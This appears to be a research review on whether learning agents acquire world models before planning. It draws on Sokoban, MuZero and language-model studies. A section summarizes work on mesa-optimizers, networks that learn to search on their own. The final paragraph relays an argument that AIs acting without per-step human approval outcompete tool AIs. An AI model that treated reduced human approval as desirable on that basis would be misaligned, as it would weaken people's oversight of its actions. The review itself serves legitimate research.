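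The raw scores aren't comparable either. The hidden-scene test offers six answers, so an agent that guesses is right one time in six, but random actions in the planning test will rarely produce the target arrangement. This difference in format could by itself explain a low planning score next to a moderate prediction score.

*WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses the same format to test modeling and planning. The system sees the start and end of an activity and has to pick the action that connects them, in the modeling test, or the correctly ordered series of actions, in the planning test. This makes the scores easier to compare, but recognizing a good plan among bad ones is easier than producing one. Both benchmarks test whether modeling can exist without planning, but to test which develops first, someone would have to run them on successive checkpoints of one system.

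### An experiment that would settle the order

A decisive experiment could start with a puzzle like Sokoban and a model-free agent with enough memory and computing time to learn to plan. The researchers would change the game so that its dynamics take some learning, for instance by making boxes slide across blue tiles until they hit something. They would train many copies of the agent from different random starting weights and save checkpoints much more often than every million moves, especially early in training.

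At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the agent's knowledge of the dynamics on the same set of boards. Probes would have to decode where a box would end up after a push in each direction, including pushes the agent would never make. The correct answers would depend only on the rules of the game, so erratic behavior early in training wouldn't distort the measurement. Probes on an untrained network would show how much of the answer probes can compute without relying on anything the agent has learned.

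Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, offer a second way to measure the dynamics, which uses an agent's estimates of future reward. Suppose an agent estimates that, for a certain goal, being in room 3 is worth 5 and being in room 4 is worth 10. If it values moving right from room 3 at 9, and the move can end only in those two rooms, it must be treating the chance of reaching room 4 as $p$, where

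$$10p + 5(1-p) = 9,$$

which gives $p = 0.8$. If the two rooms were worth the same, every value of $p$ would fit, so the method usually needs estimates for several goals. In worlds that involve chance, the general proof requires at least as many goals as there are states.

In practice, far fewer goals can be enough. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then recovered an accurate model of the arm from the agent's estimates. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at making the arm turn at chosen speeds, a kind of goal the original agent had never practiced. The estimates evidently contained more information about the arm than the agent needed for its own goals.

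Letcher and colleagues also found that better agents had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This fits the idea that competence and knowledge of the dynamics grow together. But their method, like that of Richens and colleagues, could miss a model that the agent has not yet begun to use, so the experiment would also need probes.

The researchers would measure planning by repeating Bush and colleagues' tests at every checkpoint. They would check whether the agent's plans improve while it waits, and whether altering a plan changes the agent's route. They would also test whether the plan depends on the world model, by altering the network's activity so that a blue tile registers as ordinary floor. An agent that planned with its model should then choose a different route, while an agent that only predicted should change its prediction but keep its old route.

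To test which ability comes first, researchers could give the dynamics recovered at each checkpoint to an ordinary search program. If the program solves puzzles that the agent can't solve however long it waits, the network would have had a model good enough for planning before it could plan, at least for those puzzles. This is better than comparing when the two abilities pass some threshold, because one test may be more sensitive than the other. To rule out help from the probes, the researchers would also run the program with dynamics read from an untrained network. The program should then fail to solve the puzzles.

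If the search program also fails, the cause may be the search rather than the recovered model. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) studies planners that work from images and separates cases where the search never finds a good sequence of actions from cases where the model rates a bad sequence too highly. In a puzzle game, running the same program with the true rules would show how often the search itself fails.

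The order in which the two appear wouldn't by itself show that planning depended on the world model. To test that, the researchers could take copies of an early checkpoint and give some of them extra training in prediction. If those copies began to plan sooner than copies given the same amount of other training, then limited knowledge of the dynamics had been delaying planning. The researchers could keep training other copies while clearing their memory between moves and allowing too few memory updates per move for them to search. If these copies' knowledge of the dynamics kept improving, that knowledge would not depend on planning.

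The agent might also start to plan with a crude model and then improve its model and its planning together. In that case, waiting before it acts would improve its plans even at a checkpoint where its predictions were still poor, and the search program would do no better than the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the same weights predict moves and extend plans, which makes this outcome quite likely for a DRC agent. A network that stores its predictions and its plans in separate places might develop differently, so the experiment would have to include more than one type of network.

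## What makes a partial model more accurate, and what makes planning worth adding?

An agent can benefit from a better world model without planning, as MR.Q did. *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another agent that learns to predict but never searches. More accurate predictions could keep improving such an agent's behavior without bringing it closer to comparing courses of action. So what makes a model more accurate and what makes planning worth adding are separate questions.

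### Pressures toward accuracy

Ruthenis's coverage argument is that an agent that keeps meeting new situations can't rely on stored responses. Two experiments come close to testing this. Blind navigation agents built useful maps when they trained in many houses, but an agent that trained in one house just learned its routes. Similarly, a network trained on random walks through Manhattan learned nearly the whole street map, while one trained on shortest paths didn't. But neither experiment varied only the novelty of the situations, because the single house also had fixed coordinates and the random-walk network trained on about thirty times as many rides.

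Freeman and colleagues tested the effect of hidden information more cleanly, by varying only how often their cart-and-pole agent saw a real frame. The agent's predictor learned the dynamics only when real frames were rare.

Delayed reward should also favor a more accurate model, because the agent has to connect an action with a result many steps later. But delay weakens the training signal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. A long enough delay could therefore make an accurate model both more valuable and harder to learn. No experiment seems to have tested this by varying only the delay and measuring the resulting model.

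The evidence on changing environments is indirect. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DWELL, a system built from a language model that also accepts images. It learns to predict the results of its actions and then practices on its own predictions. In one test, the researchers stopped updating the world model early and kept training the policy. In Sokoban and in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, this agent at first did as well as one whose model was still being updated, but it soon stopped improving while the other continued. The rules of the games stayed the same throughout, but the agent's behavior changed and led to situations that the old model didn't cover.

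Tagkopoulos and colleagues made only one lasting change to their bacteria's environment, after which the bacteria lost most of an outdated response. If the rules changed faster than an agent could learn them, the agent might do better with crude responses that work whichever rules apply.

A larger penalty for mistakes changes where a model has to be accurate, without requiring accuracy everywhere. The robot at the door should try it only if the chance that it is open exceeds $c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the penalty for hitting it when it is closed. When $c$ is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot can treat chances of 0.98 and 0.995 alike. When $c$ is 99, the threshold is 0.99, so the robot has to tell those two chances apart but can treat 0.6 and 0.9 alike. A larger penalty may also make the robot avoid the door, which would leave it with less experience to learn from. The effects of larger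 penalties, like those of delay, still need a controlled test.

### Accuracy only where it affects reward

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model can safely get wrong. Many planning methods estimate how good a state is by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and a current estimate $v$ of how good each state is, the update is

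$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

which is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart.

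Suppose a robot pushes a closed door, which opens with probability 0.8. A lamp above the door switches on or off at every step and has no effect on the door or the reward. An open door has a value of 10 and a closed one has a value of 0. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the value of pushing is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. A model in which the lamp never changes predicts the lamp wrongly at every step but gives the same value for pushing.

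Suppose the model can hold only one rule and must guess evenly about the other variable. A rule for the lamp removes all the uncertainty about it, one bit per step. A rule for the door removes only about 0.28 bits, because the door remains partly unpredictable. Training for predictive accuracy would therefore produce the lamp rule, while training for value would produce the door rule. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that the most accurate predictor of a given size may not be value equivalent even when another model of that size is.

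Ignoring the lamp is harmless only while the goal stays the same. Suppose the goal changes so that the open door is worth 10 if the lamp is on and 0 otherwise. If the lamp is on now, it will be off after the push, so pushing is worth 0. The model in which the lamp never changes still gives pushing a value of 7.2.

Adding policies and value functions leaves fewer value-equivalent models, until only the true one remains. In the five-room corridor, each of the fifteen probability distributions has four free numbers, because its five probabilities must add up to 1. Each new value function that the model must get right for every action can fix one more number in each distribution, so four sufficiently different functions fix them all. An agent with one goal can leave out much of the world that an agent with many goals has to model, which agrees with Richens and colleagues' bound on model error.

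Grimm and colleagues also tested whether this helps in practice. They trained models on data from random actions, either to predict transitions or to match Bellman updates, then worked out a policy from each model and tried it in the real task. The models trained to match Bellman updates did better at moving around a grid of four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole, especially when the models were small. Both kinds of model had the same data and the same limited size, so the difference came from what they were trained to get right. The researchers had to choose the value functions, though, and an agent that can't foresee its later goals has no reliable way to do that.

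### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero follows much the same principle on a large scale. Its model predicts only what is directly relevant to planning, such as future rewards, values and which moves to choose (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). The model's internal states don't have to resemble a board or a screen.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game *Breakout*. It compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the reward those actions earned. The predictions were very accurate for short series but got worse with every added step, even for the agent's usual behavior.

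The model's error was also larger for series of actions the agent was less likely to take, as He and colleagues found when they tried every possible series of four or eight actions from each sampled state. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the policies that the same agents learned later.

This is a problem for search, as it was for the Manhattan network trained on shortest paths, because the search may miss an improvement on the agent's present behavior. MuZero's policy network normally steers its search toward familiar actions, where its model is more reliable. To test the model without this guidance, the researchers removed the policy network from the search and replaced the learned value estimates with simulated play. The unguided search worked when it used the true rules of the task, but with the learned model it worked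 only to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two.

Training on reward therefore narrowed these models in two ways. They only had to represent what affects reward, and they were less accurate about actions the agent seldom took. Lower accuracy about rare actions does little harm to an agent that just follows its policy, but it limits what an agent can gain by planning.

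### How small errors ruin long plans

Suppose a plan works only if every predicted step is right, and each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A plan of $n$ steps is then wholly right with probability $p^n$:

| Chance that one step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
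| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If a habit reaches the same goal 60% of the time, a 20-step plan beats it only once the model's per-step accuracy $p$ exceeds about 0.975. Planning would still be the worse choice if the model improved from 0.80 to 0.95, but it would be clearly better at 0.99. In this example, planning becomes the better choice over a narrow range of accuracy, even if the model improves steadily.

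The steep early rise in planning success in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* fits this calculation, though it doesn't prove that compounding errors were the cause.

The assumption that prediction errors are independent is a strong one. A wrong prediction can put the model in an imagined state unlike any in its training, which makes the next error more likely. But if all the errors come from one small part of the world, a long plan that avoids that part is safe.

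A planner that picks the highest-rated of many plans is also more likely to run into a model error than an agent that considers only one. Suppose a planner considers 100 bad plans and its model has a 1% chance of wrongly rating each one a success. If those errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one bad plan looks good.

Replanning makes a model's errors less damaging. If an agent carries out the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again, a mistake about step 15 matters only if it changes what the agent does now. Suppose the agent needs to take 20 steps along a corridor, and a bad prediction makes it step backward 5% of the time. If it replans after each step, it needs about 22 steps on average. Without replanning, it would fail 64% of the time. Replanning helps only when the agent can recover from its mistakes. In Sokoban, an agent can't get a box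 out of a corner, however often it replans.

### Varied levels, limited data and harder puzzles

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether planning would emerge in a network without a built-in planner. They judged it by behavior, and expected a planning agent to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. They generated Sokoban levels at random, with far too many possible layouts to memorize, and tested the networks on new ones:

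| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, with a memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| Large image-recognition network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler image-recognition network (CNN) | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, with built-in simulation | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC, with a built-in search tree | 1% | 57% |

The DRC's advantage was much larger early in training than at the end. This may be partly because the rules for moving boxes apply in every level, while a response to one layout may not transfer to another. The DRC still did well on new levels when the researchers trained it on only a small set. It also solved considerably more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

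The task was the same throughout, so the table shows the effect of network design, but it doesn't isolate planning because the networks also differ in memory and in how well their structure suits a grid. The simpler image-recognition network solved 92% of the levels, so a network can solve most ordinary levels without the DRC's repeated updates. I2A and ATreeC have built-in planning structures but scored low, so such a structure doesn't guarantee an advantage.

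Evidence from inside a DRC agent makes it more likely that planning explains its success on new levels. Bush and colleagues found that an agent trained with four boxes still formed plans linking boxes to targets when there were five or six. A procedure that traces routes can handle another box without storing a new response for every arrangement.

How much extra time before acting helps also depends on how hard the puzzle is. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured how many more levels a DRC agent solved when it stood still for eight steps first. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The agent had probably learned to solve the medium levels without a pause. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey likewise gained little from planning in open water, where fixed routes already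 worked.

### At which stage search helps MuZero

It is hard to remove search from an agent that learned to search, but MuZero's search is a separate component. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched this search on and off at different stages across eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robots. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

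| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one-step predictions | 46.7% |
| In training, only to improve what the policy learns from | 68.5% |
| In training, only to choose actions | 66.7% |

None of these three versions searched during testing. Search could help during training in two ways, by giving the policy better examples to imitate and by leading the agent to more useful experience. Each alone raised the score by about 20 points.

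Searching during the test added much less. According to He and colleagues' summary, it gave no significant improvement over the policy network in most of the tasks, even with a large search budget. In their own work, He and colleagues found that search helped substantially throughout training. These results may be compatible, because search has less to improve once a policy has nearly finished learning.

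Most of MuZero's gain therefore comes from what Bush and colleagues call background planning. A learner could be under pressure to search while it practices, but under little pressure to continue once it has good habits.

Hamrick and colleagues also found that deep search was often unnecessary. Looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go, and more elaborate search helped mainly in the hardest reasoning tasks. This fits with how errors compound. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, a two-step prediction is right about 90% of the time. The agent can then use a learned estimate of how good the position is instead of planning further. Planning alone did not let agents generalize strongly to unfamiliar mazes.

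### Conditions for learned search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce what they call a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches for good actions by itself. Their argument is theoretical and considers both the task and the training method.

The main condition on the task is variety. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply a total of $P$ bits of improvement, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. It costs $f(x)$ bits to build a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits by itself in every situation. The total for each situation is then

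$$x + \frac{P - f(x)}{N}.$$

Suppose a search procedure takes 1,000 bits to build and supplies 10 bits in each of $N$ kinds of situation. It is worth adding only if $10N > 1{,}000$, that is, if there are more than 100 kinds of situation. With fewer, it is better to use training to refine a separate response to each kind.

The Sokoban results point in the same direction as this argument, but they don't fit its assumption of separate policies, because different levels have much in common. Heuristics learned in one level often work in others, so there are far fewer truly separate situations than levels. A direct test would train identical networks on different numbers of levels and look for plans inside each network. Guez and colleagues limited the number of levels, but they measured success on new levels rather than internal plans.

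Hubinger and colleagues also expect training that favors simple solutions to favor search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Findings from DRC agents support this. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the same weights extend a plan at every square of the board, and Bush and colleagues' agent used its planning method when there were extra boxes.

The network must also be able to represent a search procedure, and training must be able to find it. The DRC has no built-in search, but its structure makes a search across a board much easier to learn. A similar network without the grid layout in its memory solved only 74% of the Sokoban levels after a billion steps.

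Hubinger and colleagues thought that if designers built search into a system, its network could have less need to learn its own. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's policy network plays well without the search that trained it. This doesn't settle the question, because the network could be storing good responses or could have learned some search of its own.

The paper predicted that learned search would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Guez and colleagues had already introduced the DRC in January 2019, and Bush and colleagues later showed that an agent of this type forms and evaluates plans. Learned search therefore does not need a very advanced system, at least for the task of pushing boxes around a grid.

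### Training agents to plan

Some recent methods train planning directly, so researchers can vary the planner while keeping the world model the same. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* introduces a planner called RP1. RP1 starts with a blank plan, runs it through the model, and receives a score for the predicted outcome and information about how small changes to the plan would affect that score. A network then revises the plan, and the process repeats. RP1 runs the model 9 times per decision, while the strongest standard method, a random search, runs it 9,000 times.

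The paper also proves that an accurate model may still be a poor guide to planning. Planners often score an outcome by its distance from the goal in the model's internal coordinates. Suppose someone stretches a city map tenfold from north to south. The map can still predict exactly where every move leads, but a shop one block north now looks farther away than one five blocks east. An alternative is to learn how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. With goals 100 steps away and one of the paper's two world models, the success rates were:

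| Planner and score | Passing between two rooms | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, distance in the model | 13.3% | 58.0% |
| Random search, learned number of steps | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| RP1, learned number of steps | 99.3% | 85.3% |

The first two rows differ only in the score, and the last two differ only in how the planner revises its plan. Better scoring made planning much more useful here without changing the model's accuracy. But when the task was to move a two-jointed arm, the learned score lowered random search's success rate from 98.7% to 88.0%. The cube results look better than they are, because a robot that did nothing succeeded 45.3% of the time.

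RP1 also exploited errors in its model. In some failed attempts, the robot's grip missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. Retraining the model and then the planner raised the success rate from 92.7% to 95.0% for moving the cube to a goal 25 steps away. With the other world model, the rate rose from 85.3% to 93.3%.

For language models, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, tested whether an agent can learn to plan just by copying the form of a plan. They trained two versions of a model with 2 billion parameters on records of agents using tools. In one version, they inserted summaries of what would happen next and estimates of the chance of success. They then taught copies of both versions either to act directly or to write a forecast first. These are their average scores on questions that required searching Wikipedia:

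| Early training | Acts directly | Writes a forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records, before reward training | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| Records with forecasts, before reward training | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| Ordinary records, after reward training | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Records with forecasts, after reward training | 45.2 | 49.1 |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of writing forecasts, and comparing the rows at each stage shows the effect of earlier training in prediction. Before reward training, writing forecasts slightly lowered the score of the model with little practice at prediction and raised the score of the model with more. After reward training, writing forecasts raised both scores, but the model with more practice gained about four times as much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to predict before it learns the format of a plan.

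The result fits the idea that planning helps only once predictions are good enough, but some of the differences are small. Another language model supplied the estimates of success in the training records, so the better-prepared agent may have learned something from them besides how to predict. The agent writes one forecast with one estimate of success before it acts. It doesn't have to compare this plan with another, so the higher score isn't evidence that it searches among alternatives.

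In a final stage, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the agent for forecasts that came true and for accurate estimates of its own success, and used those estimates to guide its actions. The average rose from 49.1 to 50.6. This stage changed both how the agent learned to predict and how it learned to act, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone.

DWELL does only background planning, because it uses imagined experience just for practice. With the same language model and the same amount of real experience, DWELL solved 53% of its Sokoban puzzles, compared with 29% for the better of two model-free methods. In FrozenLake, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 22%. In first-person navigation, however, a model-free method reached 73% and DWELL only 39%.

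The researchers suggest that imagined outcomes add little in the navigation task because the view often makes the right move obvious. The comparison with model-free methods doesn't isolate the effect of imagined practice, because DWELL also learned from a separate network already trained on video. When the researchers removed only DWELL's training in predicting the results of its actions, performance fell sharply in both Sokoban and navigation, so this training helped even in the task where DWELL did worse than an agent without a world model.

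## Do systems stay at the halfway stage?

A system that models its world without planning may stay as it is, lose what it has learned, or go on to plan. It may also be a former planner that now acts out of habit.

A system might stay at the halfway stage because more training of the same kind wouldn't move it further, or because people choose to leave it there. A weather model doesn't plan, but nobody trains it to achieve goals, so we can't infer from it how training with reward would change it.

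### When habits already earn most of the reward

In *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Ruthenis argues that an early heuristic can keep a better one from forming. Suppose a greenhouse controller earns reward for moist soil. Its tap fills a tank, which drips into the soil. The controller's first model includes the tank but not the soil, so it learns to keep the tank full, which nearly always keeps the soil moist. Later its model expands to include the soil, and a heuristic aimed directly at moisture would do slightly better on very hot days.

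By then the old heuristic has a long record of success. Ruthenis assumes that heuristics carry weight in proportion to their past success, and that when two conflict, the one with more weight wins. The new heuristic could add only the little reward that the old one misses, so it never gains enough weight to take over. The controller keeps pursuing a full tank, which is only a proxy for what earns the reward. Ruthenis expects this to be common, because the model develops alongside the heuristics and good proxies appear before the real source of reward does.

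The same argument would keep out a planner that did only slightly better than habit. But "never" is too strong for a system that learns by small adjustments. Suppose training adjusts one number, $\theta$, that sets how often the planner chooses the action instead of the habit, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the planner earns $\Delta$ more reward per decision, training that follows the slope of average reward changes $\theta$ at the rate

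$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

With $\Delta = 0.05$, a planner that starts with control of one decision in ten controls half of them after about 270 units of training time. A planner that starts with one in a thousand takes about 20,000 units. So the habit delays the planner without blocking it. But training may well end before the planner reaches that point, and random variation in reward could hide such a small advantage.

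Some indirect evidence suggests that reward training favors what already works. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes language models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku. Their success on a single attempt rose slightly, but the share of puzzles they could solve in at least one of several attempts fell. The agents became more consistent and less varied, which leaves fewer chances to find a better method. But no one showed that a better method existed and that training favored a worse one.

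Ruthenis thinks lock-in would disappear if a system often replaced its heuristics with slightly better ones, but doubts this would happen without intelligent oversight. Some networks have made this kind of replacement without oversight during very long training runs.

### Abilities that fade with more training

These networks had learned to use new information in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labeled characters and then an unlabeled one, and some of the eight were always examples of the character to be labeled. A network could copy the label from a matching example or memorize the labels, which stayed the same throughout training.

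To see which method a network used, the researchers tested it with labels assigned at random, so that only copying from the sequence would work. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined, while the network's error on its training task kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings didn't show the decline because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on this test peaked. Making the networks deeper didn't prevent the decline, but penalizing large weights did, at least for as long as the researchers kept training.

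Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer network to find out why. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It recalled a character's label from training but gave that label only if it also appeared in the sequence. Suppose training always gave character X the label 24 and Y the label 25, and a test sequence swaps them. Early in training, the network would follow the sequence and label X as 25, but later it would answer 24.

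Both strategies used the second layer in the same way, but they competed in the first layer because they needed different things from it. Sharing the second layer also helped the early strategy appear. A new network learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy.

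These experiments give evidence both for and against lock-in. The researchers trained a network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched to data that allowed either strategy. Copying appeared for a while if they switched early, but never if they switched late. An established strategy can therefore prevent another from appearing. But long training favors the hybrid anyway, so this doesn't show a worse strategy blocking a better one. The fading of copying is closer to a test of Ruthenis's claim, and the result went against it. Copying came first and already solved the task, yet a strategy with a slight advantage displaced it. When the researchers removed that advantage by making the matching example an identical image, copying persisted.

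*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve competition. On this account, the network is always approaching a solution that memorizes its training tasks. An early, simplified version of that solution also works on new tasks, but this ability fades as the network learns the rest of the solution.

Like a world model, the ability to copy a label lets a network respond to a situation for which it has no stored answer, although copying does not itself model the world. The experiments show that training can remove this ability when stored answers do slightly better on the training data.

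A language model can lose a rule about the meaning of its text in a similar way. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a small model on web text and tested whether it followed "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". It was correct 94% of the time by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500. The bacteria stopped anticipating maltose when maltose stopped following lactose, but the model lost the rule while the data still contained evidence for it. Its growing tendency to predict "he", the more common word, had overridden the rule. The rule survived in all nine runs with models trained on simple children's stories, where the text supports it far more often.

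Adding supporting text afterward didn't restore the rule in any run that passed the controls. Among the public Pythia models, the smallest lost the most, while those with 410 million parameters or more kept the rule. This makes it risky to assume that today's much larger models lose such rules, though they might still lose rarer ones.

### What reward training does to a language model's knowledge

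Reward training changes the task, so it could erode a world model that prediction alone would have preserved. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that chat models, which at the time were usually trained on human ratings, predicted ordinary text worse than the base models they came from, even after both had further training on the same text. The researchers suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental, because an agent has to make its own future actions predictable to carry out a long piece of work, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in what other people might write.

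A model can get worse at predicting text without losing knowledge. If a forum post asks a question that most people get wrong, a base model should give the popular wrong answer a high probability, because that answer usually comes next. A model trained to be correct should give it a low probability, even if it still contains the information about what people believe. Its probabilities now describe what it will do rather than what others will write.

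Tests of how well models predict human choices support this reading. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that in bargaining and other multi-round games, base models predicted people's decisions better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models usually predicted better in one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people behave more as theory recommends, so a general loss of knowledge wouldn't explain why they did worse in the multi-round games.

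Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar decline across a very large collection of psychology experiments. The effect was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training doesn't necessarily cause this decline. Centaur, a model given extra training on data from such experiments, got better at predicting people's behavior, even in tasks it hadn't trained on.

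Average scores on factual questions can hide losses, because a model may forget one fact and learn another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it, correcting for guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was higher on questions about culture and general knowledge, and lower in larger models. Some of these models may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it when asked.

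Post-training more clearly harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the average gap between the two on factual questions rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in one model after post-training. A planner that relied on that model's confidence would overrate bad plans.

An agent can also get better at acting while its stated predictions get worse. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict what they would observe next in a simulated household. One copy earned reward for matching the true observation. Another earned it for matching an observation from some unrelated moment, and a third got reward at random. These are the results when the agents could choose from a list of permitted actions:

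| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Unrelated observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on unrelated observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. The trained copies also got stuck in loops less often and compared possible actions more often before choosing. So even the copy whose predictions got worse moved toward planning. Its low prediction score may exaggerate the damage, though, because the researchers had rewarded it for wrong answers, and it may have been able to predict better than its answers showed.

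### When planning turns into habit

Practice can move an agent from planning back to stored responses. In 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after this, while those that had made 500 kept pressing as before.

The overtrained rats may still have known what the lever did. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily shut down a small part of the prefrontal cortex in rats with long training, and the rats again pressed less for food they no longer wanted. The habit had overridden a connection between action and outcome that was still there. An overtrained rat therefore has at least a partial world model but doesn't use it to choose. This is the halfway stage, although the rat reached it after earlier using the model to choose.

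It is less clear how reliably practice has this effect. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that their five attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining had all failed. As with the earlier devaluation experiments, an animal's sensitivity to the outcome doesn't prove that it was planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

In machines, the move from planning to habit is often deliberate, because search is slow. MuZero's policy network learns from the results of its search, and most of the benefit remains when the search is turned off. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million games with positions evaluated by Stockfish, a chess program that uses search. The network estimates how good each available move is without working through the replies, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online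 games against people.

A network trained to copy a searcher's moves can also learn to do some search itself. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which had also learned from the results of search. On a set of difficult puzzles, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and interfering with the network's activity at the square of a future move disrupted its choice of current move. A system whose visible search procedure has been switched off may therefore still look ahead rather than act only from habit.

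Copied responses also don't always replace search fully. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, had a rating of 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it. A system would keep the search if it were under pressure to win, but might drop it if it were under pressure to answer quickly.

### When planning makes itself more useful

Ruthenis also describes a process that would carry a system past the halfway stage. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, planning starts as a minor influence on a network's decisions in one narrow area. By planning, the system then finds ways to earn reward that take it into unfamiliar situations. Planning still works there when heuristics fail, so training gives it more weight, and the system moves into even less familiar situations. Ruthenis's example is human society and technology, an environment that people created by planning and that their inherited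 instincts don't fit.

Suppose, as an invented example, that habits succeed 90% of the time in familiar situations and 20% in new ones, while planning succeeds 85% of the time in familiar situations and 70% in new ones. Habits do better overall until about 9% of situations are new, and planning does better after that. If a little planning is enough to push the share of new situations past that point, training will favor more planning, and the share will rise again.

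This is compatible with Ruthenis's own claim that established heuristics are impossible to depose. Lock-in happens only while the old heuristic keeps earning most of the reward, and the feedback loop changes the world until it no longer does.

The weak point is the assumption that planning succeeds 70% of the time in new situations. A model trained on familiar situations tends to be worst in unfamiliar ones, as happened with the Manhattan network that had seen only shortest paths. Its errors also compound over a long plan. If planning also succeeded only 20% of the time in new situations, the system would gain nothing by going there. The loop therefore needs a model that carries over to new situations or improves quickly in them. Even then, the loop can weaken as new situations become familiar and the system forms habits for them. No experiment seems to have followed a network through the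 whole loop.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which give people information and leave the actions to them, as a map service does. Waiting for a person to approve each step takes time and money, so a business that lets its AI act will often beat one that doesn't. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can learn to choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth doing.

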